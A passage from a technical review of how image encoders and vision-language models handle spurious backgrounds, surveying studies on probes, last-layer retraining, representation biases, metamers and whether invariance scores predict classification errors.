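A linear probe can miss a background too. Suppose a representation is a vector of two numbers. The first is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is +1 if the bird matches its background and −1 if it doesn't. Swapping the background between land and water always moves the vector by 2. But the land vectors and the water vectors have the same average, so a probe fitted by logistic regression, the usual method, ends with zero weights and 50% accuracy. Multiplying the two numbers recovers the background exactly. So does a separate linear probe for each kind of bird, because the second number alone determines the background once the kind of bird is fixed. If a probe fitted to all birds together fails to find the background, it should be refitted within each class before anyone concludes that the background is gone.

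### Object features under a head that uses the background

Conversely, a classifier can fail on birds with mismatched backgrounds even when its encoder represents the birds well. To look for this, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet50 on three versions of Waterbirds, then tested it on ordinary composites and on the same birds on plain grey backgrounds.

| Training pictures with matching background | Worst group, ordinary composites | Worst group, grey background |
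|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The three networks perform almost equally well when the background isn't misleading. Kirichenko and colleagues then discarded each head and fitted a new one to the frozen vectors, using balanced data and a penalty that sets unneeded weights to zero. In their main experiments, this last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-95% from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by the groups' shares of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background no longer helped with the matched birds. For an encoder trained without any mismatched birds, a new head raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%.

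They also reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious cue. When bird and background matched in 95% of pictures, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary composites and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds. Whether the bird or the background misleads the classifier depends largely on the training labels rather than on a fixed bias toward backgrounds.

A control in the paper's appendix shows that most of the readable bird information on Waterbirds came from ImageNet. An encoder trained only on ImageNet reached 88.7% with a new head, while an encoder trained on Waterbirds from random weights reached only 53.9%. This weakens the evidence from Waterbirds that networks learn the object thoroughly even when the background would do. The order was reversed on CelebA, a far larger set of celebrity portraits in which the label is hair colour and gender is the spurious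 cue. There the encoder trained from random weights reached 85.0%, and the ImageNet encoder only 73.1%.

Training on a perfect correlation can also remove object information. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on pictures in which colour and shape both always matched the label. Afterwards, colour was almost perfectly readable, while shape was less readable at two of AlexNet's layers than before training. When shape and texture were the redundant pair, shape was the more readable after training. In both cases, the more readable feature had also been easier to read from the untrained network. In a simple network with binary inputs, an easier feature that matched the label 80% of the time even displaced a harder one that matched it 90% of the time.

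Kirichenko and colleagues tested perfect correlations with Dominoes, pictures that stack a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a harder image that determines the label. When the digit always matched the label, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%, but a new head still classified the harder image well for two of the three kinds tested. They also trained other networks on the digits alone and then fitted heads for the harder images. These heads reached 92.5% when the harder image was another digit, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for cars and trucks. The network trained on whole dominoes did clearly better only when the harder image was a digit, at 99%. The high accuracy for clothing is therefore not evidence that the network had learned anything about clothes, because features learned from digits alone work just as well.

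### When a new head is not enough

Last-layer retraining rests on an assumption that *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) spells out: the encoder still extracts the features that determine the label, and the head merely gives the spurious one too much weight. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, worked out when this holds for a two-layer linear network. They compare two kinds of noise. Core noise is the disagreement between the object and the label, for instance because annotators mislabelled some birds. Spurious noise is the disagreement between the background and the label. With standard deviations η_core and η_spu, the training loss is smallest when the object receives a share

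α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

of the weight and the background receives the rest. If the core noise is half the spurious noise, α is 0.8. If it is twice the spurious noise, α is 0.2. Imagine that the representation is a single number that mixes object and background in these proportions. To bring the object back to full strength, a new head has to multiply the number by 1.25 in the first case and by 5 in the second, and it multiplies the background's contribution by the same factor.

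Ye and colleagues prove that if the core noise η_core is smaller than the spurious noise η_spu, then after long training the error with a new head is at most 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the best possible error. If the core noise is larger, they prove that the error stays above the best possible error by an amount that can grow with the same ratio. Waterbirds-95% easily meets the first condition, because it has 5% spurious noise and, in principle, no core noise.

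They then broke the condition by flipping labels. With clean labels, training the encoder on Waterbirds raised the worst-group accuracy of a new head by 1.8 points over the ImageNet encoder. With 10% of labels flipped, training lowered it by 5.5 points, and the harm began at 6%, just above the spurious noise. Their remedy freezes some features of the original encoder before training the rest. At 10% noise it gave 92.4%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training. (These figures use two groups, land and water, instead of four, so they are not comparable with those of Kirichenko and colleagues.) Waterbirds-100% has neither kind of noise, and the theorems don't determine whether training helps or harms there. The 89.9% on that dataset is probably due in large part to ImageNet pretraining.

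Some researchers had reported that a new head helps even when its data are as unbalanced as the original training set, which would make the balancing rule less important. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) attributed the benefit to better group balance in the new head's data. They first suspected neural collapse, in which the training vectors of each class shrink towards a single point while those of new pictures stay spread out, but they found no sign of it on four standard datasets within the usual training time. Retraining gave no improvement over ordinary training when the new head's data had the same group balance as the training set, and a large improvement when the balance was better. A head refitted to unbalanced data is therefore a poor test of what the encoder holds.

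A new head also can't separate what the encoder has already mixed. Many convolutional networks end by averaging each feature map, the grid of one unit's responses across the picture, into a single number. If a unit responds to a wing in one place and to waves in another, the average combines both responses, and the head can only keep or drop them together. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured the effect of this mixing on Dominoes images with a digit beside a small photograph. They replaced one half of the picture at a time, recorded how much the output changed, and computed what share of the total change came from replacing the photograph.

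| Network | Photograph's share of the effect on the output |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9% |
| New head | 81.6% |
| New head and learned weighting of positions | 95.2% |
| Trained without the correlation | 95.6% |

The third network replaces the plain average with a weighted one, and learns a weight for each position from balanced data. Its result shows that the encoder kept the two halves separate by position until the averaging step merged them. The method suits Dominoes because the halves never overlap, whereas in a photograph the scenery runs up to the bird's outline.

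Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had instead found that separate groups of units in their networks learned the core and the spurious feature, and that a new head worked by lowering the weights on the spurious group. The difference may arise because their detailed analysis used small two-layer networks with binary inputs, which have no averaging step. For an image encoder, it's safer to measure how much of the background's influence a new head removes than to assume that it can remove all of it.

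### Why a large feature need not be an important one

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether the factor with the largest share of the variance is the one that matters most to the network. They trained a small network on 32 binary inputs to report two features through separate outputs, making the features equally important by design. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The two were statistically independent, and the network learned both perfectly, including on new inputs.

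*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in the layer just before the outputs, and the hard one for about 5%. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, since teaching the hard feature first narrowed it but didn't close it. Another part arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, each leaving a different pattern in the vectors, so no single pattern accounts for all the variance. In the 2024 study, the gap disappeared when the hard feature was taught first and every pattern of the four inputs was counted. Features present in 10% of the training inputs also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, again with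 perfect accuracy on both.

The small feature controlled the output at least as effectively. Lampinen and colleagues computed the difference between the typical vectors with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of it. Moving along the easy feature's direction flipped the easy answer for every input and left the hard answers unchanged. Moving along the hard feature's direction did the reverse, except at extreme multiples, and required a smaller movement.

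One can't simply correct for the bias, because its direction varies. In pictures of single objects, colour accounted for more variance than shape in plain convolutional networks. Shape accounted for more in ResNets, although they too learned colour first. With three objects in each picture, colour and texture accounted for more variance than shape in both types of network.

The 2025 follow-up describes how this affects common methods of analysis. Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variance. With only the top two components, the network above still identified the easy feature perfectly but was at chance on the hard one, which needed at least four. A two-dimensional map of bird vectors could lose the background in the same way. Representational similarity analysis compares two networks by correlating their tables of distances between inputs. By this measure, a network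 that computed both features looked much like one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard tasks could even look less similar to each other than to a network trained on easier tasks.

Background and foreground scores are both computed from distances, so they have the same bias. A high foreground score may come mainly from plumage colour, while bill shape, which might separate two species better, adds almost nothing to the distance. We can check this by training an object probe on the actual task.

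The size of a shift affects what a later head learns. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on these representations for a label that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers favoured the easy feature. This preference was stronger when both features predicted the label better. In data like Waterbirds-100%, a head is therefore more likely to rely on the background if it causes a large shift than if it causes a small one, even though a probe can read the background perfectly in both cases.

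### Readable information that the model does not use

A probe can read the background from a model's representations even if the model's own head doesn't use it. Qiu and colleagues found that the spurious feature was still readable in networks that had fully learned the core one. In Hermann and Lampinen's binary-input experiments, probes read the easy feature fairly well even when it was unrelated to the label, but they read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. A successful probe is therefore weaker evidence that a network uses a property when that property is simple, such as the colour of the scenery, than when it is complicated.

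Following the philosophy of neuroscience, Lampinen and colleagues count activity as a representation of something if one can reliably decode that thing from the activity and if changing the activity changes behaviour in the expected way. A background swap can test the second condition, and so can moving the vector along the probe's direction w. Moving the vector is the cleaner test of a direction because it adds no pasted edges, but it may produce vectors that no real picture would.

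### Separable groups and the balance of training data

How well a linear probe can read out the background limits how much a linear head's accuracy can differ between backgrounds. Suppose a head correctly classifies 90% of waterbirds on water and 70% of waterbirds on land. The same head can serve as a background probe for these pictures if "waterbird" is read as "water" and "landbird" as "land". It is then right on 90% of the water pictures and 30% of the land pictures, which gives an average, or balanced accuracy, of 60%. In general, a gap of g between the head's two accuracies gives a probe with a balanced accuracy of (1 + g)/2, so if the best possible linear probe within a class has balanced accuracy p, no linear head can have a gap larger than 2p − 1 in that class. A p of 55% limits the gap to 10 points, while a p of 99% allows 98 points. The encoder with the shift of 0.1 has practically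 no limit, however low its sensitivity score. A fitted probe may be less accurate than the best one, so in practice the limit is an estimate.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, use a similar idea to predict when the make-up of the training data matters. They measure the separation between two subgroups by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups assign to any set of vectors. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They compute it within each class and average. Their theorem compares two heads on the same encoder, fitted to data with different shares of the subgroups. If the distance is at most ε in each class, a subgroup's accuracy differs between the heads by at most

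2ε + the difference in overall accuracy.

They tested the idea on coloured digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments. For each attribute, such as a patient's sex or the source of an image, they built 11 training sets of equal size in which one subgroup's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The effects ranged from none to substantial. Accuracy on older patients' X-rays was the same whether or not the training set included any of them, while accuracy on skin images from one source fell by almost 10% when the training set had no images from that source.

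A network that sorts digits into odd and even doesn't need their colour, but it must represent which digit is shown. The separation between high digits (above five) and low digits (below five) was 0.17. The separation between red and green digits was about half that, close to the value for random groups. Accuracy on high or low digits dropped sharply as their share of the training data shrank, but accuracy on red or green digits hardly changed when their share did.

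On the other datasets, too, more separable subgroups were more sensitive to their share of the data. With two large encoders for medical images, the correlations between separability and sensitivity ranged from 0.60 to 0.95. Balancing the data by imaging procedure or viewing angle, the most separable attributes, raised mean subgroup accuracy by two to three points, but balancing by gender or race had little effect. Neither a subgroup's rarity in the earlier training data nor the model's initial accuracy on it consistently predicted its sensitivity.

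The causal evidence is weaker. Alloula and colleagues added a term to the training loss that reduced the separation by about 13%, and the average slope of accuracy against the subgroup's share fell from 0.01 to 0.00, a small change from an already small value. Estimates of the separation also run too high in small samples, and the smallest subgroup in the skin data had only 60 images. Their experiments varied how common a subgroup was, whereas Waterbirds varies how strongly the background correlates with the label. The probe's limit on the gap is more relevant to the imbalance in Waterbirds because it holds for any linear head, whatever data the head was trained on.

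## When low sensitivity means the content is ignored

Real networks can have milder versions of the fault in an encoder that gives every photograph the same vector. They may respond weakly to every change in the picture, or strongly to many changes but not to the one that determines the right answer. In either case, the network can get a low background score.

### Untrained networks

Kvinge and colleagues found weak responses when they ran their rotation test on untrained convolutional networks, which have random weights. They also tested two kinds of network trained on digits, ordinary ones and ones with built-in rotation. The test images included digits, noisy and blurred digits, other handwritten characters and greyscale photographs.

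They measured invariance at the output and in the representation. At the output, they compared the class probabilities for each rotated copy with the average over all the copies, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The untrained networks were far more invariant than either trained kind. In the representation, they used Euclidean distance divided by the typical distance between pictures, and there the untrained networks were much less invariant than both trained kinds.

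Kvinge and colleagues suspect that an untrained network is insensitive to its input. The output measure has no normaliser, so it counts a weak response to rotation as invariance even if the network responds just as weakly to a completely different picture. The representation measure divides by a normaliser that shrinks along with the response, so the overall weakness cancels out.

For example, two hypothetical networks each represent a picture by one number, z, and calculate the probability that the picture shows a particular digit as 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

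| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| z before and after rotation | 0.01 and −0.01 | 6 and 3 |
| Probability before and after | 50.25% and 49.75% | 99.8% and 95.3% |
| Average KL divergence from the mean | 0.00001 | 0.013 |
| Typical distance between two pictures | 0.02 | 7 |
| Movement of z divided by that distance | 1 | 0.43 |

At the output, the trained network appears about a thousand times more sensitive to rotation than the untrained network. But the rotation changes only the untrained network's prediction.

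A background swap that barely changes the class probabilities is therefore weak evidence of invariance until we know how much changing the bird alters them. The normaliser solves this problem only if the network responds weakly to everything, because a strong response to something else, such as the time of day, also lowers the score. Kvinge and colleagues also warn that apparent invariance on pictures very unlike the training data may only be insensitivity. For example, a bird encoder could score well on pictures of tractors because it barely responds to any change in them.

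### Different content, same activations

Early research on adversarial examples used pictures altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network's answer changes. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied the reverse case, which they called excessive invariance. They altered pictures so much that a person would give a different answer, while the network's activations stayed the same.

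To produce such pictures, they built a classifier that can run backwards. It turns a picture x into a vector F(x) with as many numbers as the picture itself. A small part of this vector, s, holds the class scores, one for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The classifier doesn't use the remaining numbers, n. Because F is invertible, one can combine the scores from picture A with the unused numbers from picture B and compute the picture that belongs to the combination:

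x* = F⁻¹( s(A), n(B) ).

By construction, x* has exactly the same 1,000 class scores as A, but B dominates its appearance. Jacobsen and colleagues could pair almost any visible content with any set of scores.

The network's first guess was wrong on 29.5% of ImageNet's validation pictures, which puts it between ResNet18 (30.4%) and ResNet50 (24.7%). An ordinary ResNet152 can't be run backwards, so the researchers instead searched for pictures whose scores nearly matched those of another picture, and they found the same failure.

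Some different pictures must get the same scores, because a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers and the vector of scores has only 1,000. This would be harmless if pictures with the same scores always showed the same class.

A simpler experiment showed that even perfect test accuracy does not rule the problem out. The task was to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. The trained network classified every test point correctly, but the researchers could still move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained on the numbers in the network that the first didn't use, did not fail in the same way, so the network did contain the information that the first classifier ignored.

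Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem partly to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Once a few features predict the label well, using the others lowers the loss very little. To fix this, they add a penalty when a second classifier can predict the label from the outputs the first one doesn't use.

A bird classifier could have the same fault while ignoring the background completely. If plumage colour is enough to separate the classes in training, the scores may not depend on the bill, the feet or the body shape. Replacing the background or most of the bird would then leave the scores unchanged. The fault also depends on the layer measured. In the invertible network, only the class scores are excessively invariant, because the full vector keeps every detail of the picture. Deliberately constructed pictures also don't show how often two ordinary photographs with different content get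 the same scores.

### Metamers

Vision scientists call two stimuli metamers if they differ physically but look the same to a person. A model metamer is a picture that produces nearly the same activations in a chosen layer of a network as some reference picture. To make one, researchers usually start from a picture with little structure, such as noise. They compute

‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖,

where a holds the layer's activations for the reference and a′ those for the new picture. They then adjust the pixels to reduce this error, often over thousands of steps. If the reference shows a duck and people see no duck in the result, that layer gives nearly the same vector to two pictures that people would never confuse.

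In late layers, low sensitivity often means the content is ignored. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier trials by Feather and colleagues, in which people often could not recognise metamers made from the later layers of standard networks. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier to recognise. People were also more likely to recognise metamers that other networks could classify, which suggests that each network has invariances that other networks don't share.

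Lukas and colleagues tested this idea by making one picture match several networks, switching to a different network every ten steps for 40,000 steps. At 80% of the networks' depth, metamers for single networks were unrecognisable, while a set of four convolutional networks produced recognisable ones. A metamer counted as recognisable if other classifiers gave it the same class as its reference, and no people took part. Matching four networks also constrains a picture more than matching one, so it should look more like the reference even if the networks' shared invariances have nothing to do with human vision.

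*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025), a related study, did include human participants. The team started from a picture that strongly activates one class unit of a ResNet50, such as the unit for cups. They then searched for pictures whose representations at a chosen layer differed as much as possible from the original's, while keeping the unit's activation close to its original value. Only that unit has to match, and only roughly, so these pictures are not strict metamers. When the search changed pixels and the network was adversarially trained, the unit's activation fell by 34% on average.

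Changes at the pixel level mainly affected brightness and contrast, while changes in middle and deep layers mainly affected texture and pose. Twenty-five people and several other networks sorted the resulting pictures into 12 categories. When the search varied deep layers, the adversarially trained network's pictures became harder to recognise, while the standard network's became easier. The adversarially trained network's pictures were more recognisable overall, but by less in the deep layers. How far a network's invariances agree with human judgement therefore depends on the layer as well as the training.

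A background swap tests one change the researcher chose in advance, while a metamer search can find changes nobody thought of. For an encoder with a low background score, one could build a metamer of a composite at the layer that feeds the head and check whether the bird is still visible. If it isn't, the encoder may be ignoring the bird, although the metamer may be so unlike a photograph that no similar input would occur in use.

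### One arbitrary vector for each class

The background-invariance training of Zaazou and Thomas normally gives every bird its own target, the average of its vectors over many backgrounds. In one experiment, they replaced these targets with two random perpendicular unit vectors and trained the encoder to map every waterbird to one and every landbird to the other, on any background. They kept the same loss and the same kind and number of composites. They then froze the encoder and fitted a new linear head for each task.

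On Waterbirds, average accuracy was 93.5% and worst-group accuracy was 90.2%, slightly below the full method's roughly 92%. The other two tasks used CounterAnimal, a collection of real photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings. Worst-group accuracy was 11.7% for telling bulbuls from bramblings and 7.1% for telling ptarmigans from prairie chickens. The full method, by contrast, improved worst-group accuracy on both pairs by more than ten points over the original encoder.

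Zaazou and Thomas conclude that mapping many pictures to one point is enough to suppress the background, but that the bird-specific targets are needed to preserve what the encoder had learned about other pictures. They suggest that the encoder trained on arbitrary vectors may have lost the ability to recognise anything outside its training composites.

The accuracy figures don't fully fit that explanation. An encoder that retained no information about the photographs should score near 50% on two equally common classes, but average accuracy was 23.1% on the first real pair and 14.7% on the second. If these were plain two-way choices, reversing every answer would raise the averages to 76.9% and 85.3%. Most test photographs may have had mismatched backgrounds, and the head may have classified them by background, in which case the encoder still responded to real scenery. The experiment clearly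 shows that success on composites need not carry over to photographs, but it doesn't conclusively show that the encoder failed to respond to the birds.

Zaazou and Thomas give no BSI for this encoder, but one can calculate its scores for the case where training succeeds perfectly. All waterbirds then share one vector, and all landbirds share another. The distance between the land and water centres and the spread within each group are both zero, so BSI is 0/0, which is undefined. The paired distances are still defined. A background swap moves the vector by 0, and replacing a waterbird with a landbird moves it by √2, or 1.41. In a large balanced set, half of all pairs are of the same class, so the average distance between pictures is 0.71. The normalised scores are therefore 0 for the background and 2 for the foreground.

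This encoder gives an albatross and a duck the same vector, even though its scores look ideal. A study whose only changes were swapping backgrounds and swapping waterbirds for landbirds would not reveal this problem. The encoder's scores on the composites also do not determine how it responds to an animal it was not trained on.

### Losing the scenery

The training made scene recognition much worse, even with its proper targets. Zaazou and Thomas compared the original CLIP encoder with the trained one on bird composites and on scene pictures from 24 categories, using captions as the head.

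| Category | Original CLIP | After background-invariance training |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 76% | 94% |
| Waterbird | 68% | 75% |
| Ocean | 81% | 1% |
| Classroom | 93% | 0% |
| Rainforest | 79% | 5% |
| Pond | 90% | 41% |
| Windmill | 97% | 70% |
| Igloo | 93% | 81% |
| Average of all 24 scene categories | 89% | 27% |

Training used scenery only as a background to ignore behind a bird, but the loss extended to pictures of scenery alone. Igloos and windmills, which are objects as much as scenes, were among the least affected categories.

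This test can't show whether the picture encoder lost information about backgrounds or only stopped matching it to the captions. The training changed the picture encoder but not the text encoder, so oceans and rainforests might still have distinct vectors that no longer lie near their captions. A linear probe on the frozen vectors would show whether they can still be told apart. Zaazou and Thomas's two-dimensional maps suggest that some information was lost, since pictures of backgrounds alone were less clearly separated after training.

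Losing information about the background matters whenever the correct answer depends on it. Zaazou and Thomas give the example of a raised arm, which may belong to a golfer or to someone hailing a taxi.

### Answers that stay the same when the picture is blurred

Vision-language models combine a picture encoder with a language model to answer questions about pictures. Their answers sometimes barely depend on the part of the picture that matters. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured this by locating the object named in each question, blurring it, and computing the KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities before and after the blur. Zhang counted an answer as insensitive if the divergence was below 0.05. Across six models and three sets of questions, between 40% and 97% of answers were insensitive.

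The models still made some use of the pictures. For one of them, Qwen3-VL, about 42% of answers were insensitive to blurring the relevant region, but only 6% were insensitive to blurring the whole picture.

Insensitive answers were not consistently worse. Zhang sorted Qwen3-VL's answers into fifths by sensitivity and compared the error rates at the two ends.

| Question set | Errors, least sensitive fifth | Errors, most sensitive fifth |
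|---|---|---|
| POPE (is a named object in the picture?) | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| MMVP (basic visual distinctions) | 15.0% | 25.0% |

Across all six models, the least sensitive fifth had about 1.7 times as many errors as the most sensitive fifth on POPE, and about the same number on MMVP. Low sensitivity can mean that a model overlooked the evidence, or that the question was easy and the answer was clear from the rest of the picture.

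The picture encoders' representations did change with the blur. On 83 insensitive cases, linear probes on the models' encoders distinguished blurred pictures from clear ones with 72% to 79% accuracy (chance is 50%). The most likely next word changed in only 2% to 11% of the same cases, so a test of the output alone would miss the encoder's response. However, detecting blur is easier than reading the blurred content, so these probes don't establish that the encoder's representation contained the right answer.

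In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) blurred whole pictures in seven steps, until outlines could not be made out. On average across twelve question sets, the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL kept the same answer at every step in 32.2% and 28.7% of cases, and a LLaVA model did so in 48.1%.

On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, 93.3% of the answers that never changed were correct, even though overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can score well on a benchmark with answers that don't depend on visual detail.

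Similar figures could also come from a model that uses clear pictures properly but says "no" whenever it can't see the object. Blurring would leave its original "no" answers unchanged, so they would still be about 93% accurate. Its original "yes" answers would turn into "no" and become mostly wrong, so overall accuracy would fall towards 50%. Degrading a picture therefore can't show by itself whether the model's original answer depended on the picture's content.

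Zhou and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem by changing the content and the right answer together. They used 197 pairs of pictures, each made up of an ordinary picture and an edited version with a different correct count, such as an ostrich with two legs and an ostrich with three. The smaller Qwen model counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but in only 6 of the edited ones. It gave the same answer after the edit in 131 of the 138 cases it had got right.

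When the model gave the familiar count for an edited picture, a probe at some intermediate layer of the language model often still gave the true count a probability above one half. This happened in 49.8% of these cases for the smaller Qwen model and 62.5% for the larger. The team then copied internal states from the run on an edited picture into the run on the matching unedited picture. Copying states from late layers moved the answer towards the edited count, while copying from early layers had almost no effect. In many of the failures, then, the correct count was present partway through the network but had little influence on the answer.

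### When groups have different base rates

In fairness research, invariance usually means that the vectors have the same distribution in every group, such as each sex or ethnicity, so that nobody can infer a person's group from them. This is stricter than requiring a vector to stay unchanged after a swap. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this requirement makes errors unavoidable whenever the outcome is more common in one group than in another.

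Two groups have 100 people each. In group A, 50 have a disease, and in group B, 20 do. If the vectors have the same distribution in both groups and the head uses only the vectors, it must flag the same share of each group. The table gives the smallest possible number of errors.

| People flagged in each group | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 35 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
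| 50 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

In general, if a model flags the same share q of each group and the true shares are π_A and π_B, its error rates are at least |π_A − q| and |π_B − q|. Their sum is therefore at least |π_A − π_B|, which is 0.3 in the example. A better encoder or head can't lower this bound.

Parikh and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets about people or communities and on two chest X-ray tasks. In the main experiment, they first removed half of the positive cases from one group to widen the difference in base rates. On the Dutch dataset, training for invariance reduced AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71. AUROC measures how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones, and 0.5 is chance. The equalised-odds gap, which compares the groups' error rates among people with the same true outcome, grew from 0.05 to 0.31.

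That gap grew on four of the five tables. It shrank on the fifth, COMPAS, from 0.15 to 0.11, and roughly halved on both X-ray tasks. The theory rules out a zero gap for any useful prediction when base rates differ, but it doesn't require the gap to grow. The invariance was also incomplete, since probes could still partly recover the patient's sex from the X-ray vectors.

A milder condition requires equal distributions only among people with the same true outcome. On Dutch, it left AUROC at 0.89 and reduced the gap to 0.03. But if one group's cases are more severe, the aligned vectors don't show that difference.

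The bound also applies to Waterbirds. In its training set, 85% of the pictures on water show waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those on land. If an encoder's vectors had the same distribution on water and on land, the error rates on the two backgrounds would add up to at least 84 percentage points. Requiring the distributions to match would therefore penalise an encoder for recognising birds. Invariance to background swaps does not force such errors, because an encoder that gives each bird the same vector on every background can still support perfect predictions. Parikh and colleagues draw the same distinction between a model whose answer stays the same when only the group changes and a representation that is independent of the group.

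### Changing the foreground too

Running the foreground swap as well helps show whether a low background score comes from ignoring the content. The new object should call for a different answer, and the response should be large if the network uses the content.

What counts as a "large" response needs to be fixed in advance. One possible standard is the encoder's response to a background swap, and another is its response to a different bird of the same class. Running the whole test on an untrained copy of the network gives a baseline that a trained encoder should clearly beat.

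The choice of replacement objects matters as much as the threshold. The ideal version of the two-vector encoder scores 0 and 2 on waterbirds and landbirds, so the test needs objects the encoder was not trained on, and some of the pictures should be real photographs. If later tasks will separate species, the test also needs swaps within a class, such as one gull for another, because the two-vector encoder's response to those would be zero.

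If a finished model is available, its output should be tested the same way, by editing the object so that the right answer changes and counting how often the model gives the new right answer. Counting every changed answer would be too generous, because a model that switches its answer from two legs to an incorrect five has responded to the edit without using it correctly.

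## Whether the score predicts errors

If an encoder is exactly invariant to background changes, the predictions of every head attached to it are too. Kvinge and colleagues similarly point out that once one layer of a network is invariant, all later layers are too. However, a head can also ignore background changes that the encoder responds to.

On Waterbirds, a classifier with an exactly invariant encoder would give each bird the same label on land and water backgrounds, so its accuracy on a set of landbirds would be the same whether they were pasted onto land or water. That accuracy could still be very low. Any head on the constant encoder puts all birds in one class, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

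### How small a shift has to be

Real encoders nearly always move a little, so the exact result rarely applies. For a linear head, though, one can calculate how much movement is harmless. The head gives class k the score w_k · z + c_k, where z is the vector, and predicts the class with the highest score. If class 1 beats class 2, its margin is

m = (w₁ − w₂) · z + c₁ − c₂.

A swap that shifts z by δ changes this margin by (w₁ − w₂) · δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of that change is at most ‖w₁ − w₂‖ ‖δ‖. The prediction therefore can't flip as long as

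‖w₁ − w₂‖ ‖δ‖ < m.

With more than two classes, the condition has to hold for every rival class.

If the weight difference has norm 10 and the margin is 0.5, the distance from the vector to the decision boundary is 0.5/10 = 0.05.

| Shift | Largest possible change in the margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04, any direction | 0.4 | Cannot flip |
| 0.2, any direction | 2 | May flip |
| 6, at right angles to w₁ − w₂ | 0 | Cannot flip |

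The shift of 0.2 flips the prediction only if its component toward the boundary is more than a quarter of its length. A random shift would almost never meet this condition, because in 2,048 dimensions its component along any given line is typically about 1/45 of its length, or 0.004 here. But background swaps move the vector in a consistent direction, and a head trained on data in which the background matches the label puts weight on that direction.

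The bound applies to single pictures, whereas a sensitivity score is an average, but the average can still limit how many pictures flip. If every margin is at least 0.5, a picture can flip only if its vector moves by at least 0.05. When the vectors move by 0.01 on average, at most 20% of them can move that far, so at most 20% of the pictures can flip. The average gives no such limit for pictures close to the decision boundary.

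### Accuracy under nine kinds of alteration

The clearest evidence that typical shifts cause errors comes from common alterations of whole pictures. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four CLIP and two DINOv2 encoders in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*. They altered each picture in nine ways, such as blurring, compression and artificial fog, at five strengths each. For every picture and type of alteration, they computed the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the resulting vectors. The radius is 0 if the vectors coincide and can't exceed 1, because the vectors have length one.

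They then measured the accuracy of two classifiers on the altered pictures. One matched CLIP's vectors with captions, and the other was a linear head on the larger DINOv2 encoder. The table gives some of the ImageNet results.

| Alteration | CLIP with captions | DINOv2 with a linear head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| Contrast | 67.3% | 86.4% |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% |
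| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% |
| Glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% |

Across the nine alterations, the correlation between the average radius and the loss of accuracy was 0.92 for CLIP and 0.89 for DINOv2. On Food101, a collection of food photographs, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.93. CLIP's radius was largest under defocus blur, but its accuracy fell most under glass blur.

The relationship also held among pictures altered in the same way. Accuracy on a picture's altered versions decreased roughly linearly with the picture's radius. Liu and colleagues fitted a line to half of the pictures and used it to predict accuracy on the other half with small errors.

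This evidence supports using movement to predict errors, but it may overstate how well that would work for backgrounds. Blur, unlike a background swap, alters the object's pixels as well as the scenery. It makes the object harder to recognise and also moves the vector, so errors and movement will tend to rise together even if the movement doesn't cause the errors.

### Comparing one encoder with another

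Those correlations compare alterations or pictures for a single encoder with a fixed head. The evidence is much weaker for comparisons between encoders, which someone choosing an encoder needs. Liu and colleagues' most accurate caption classifier used CLIP ViT-L/14, yet that encoder's average radius was larger than that of the smaller ViT-B/16 under every alteration and on every dataset.

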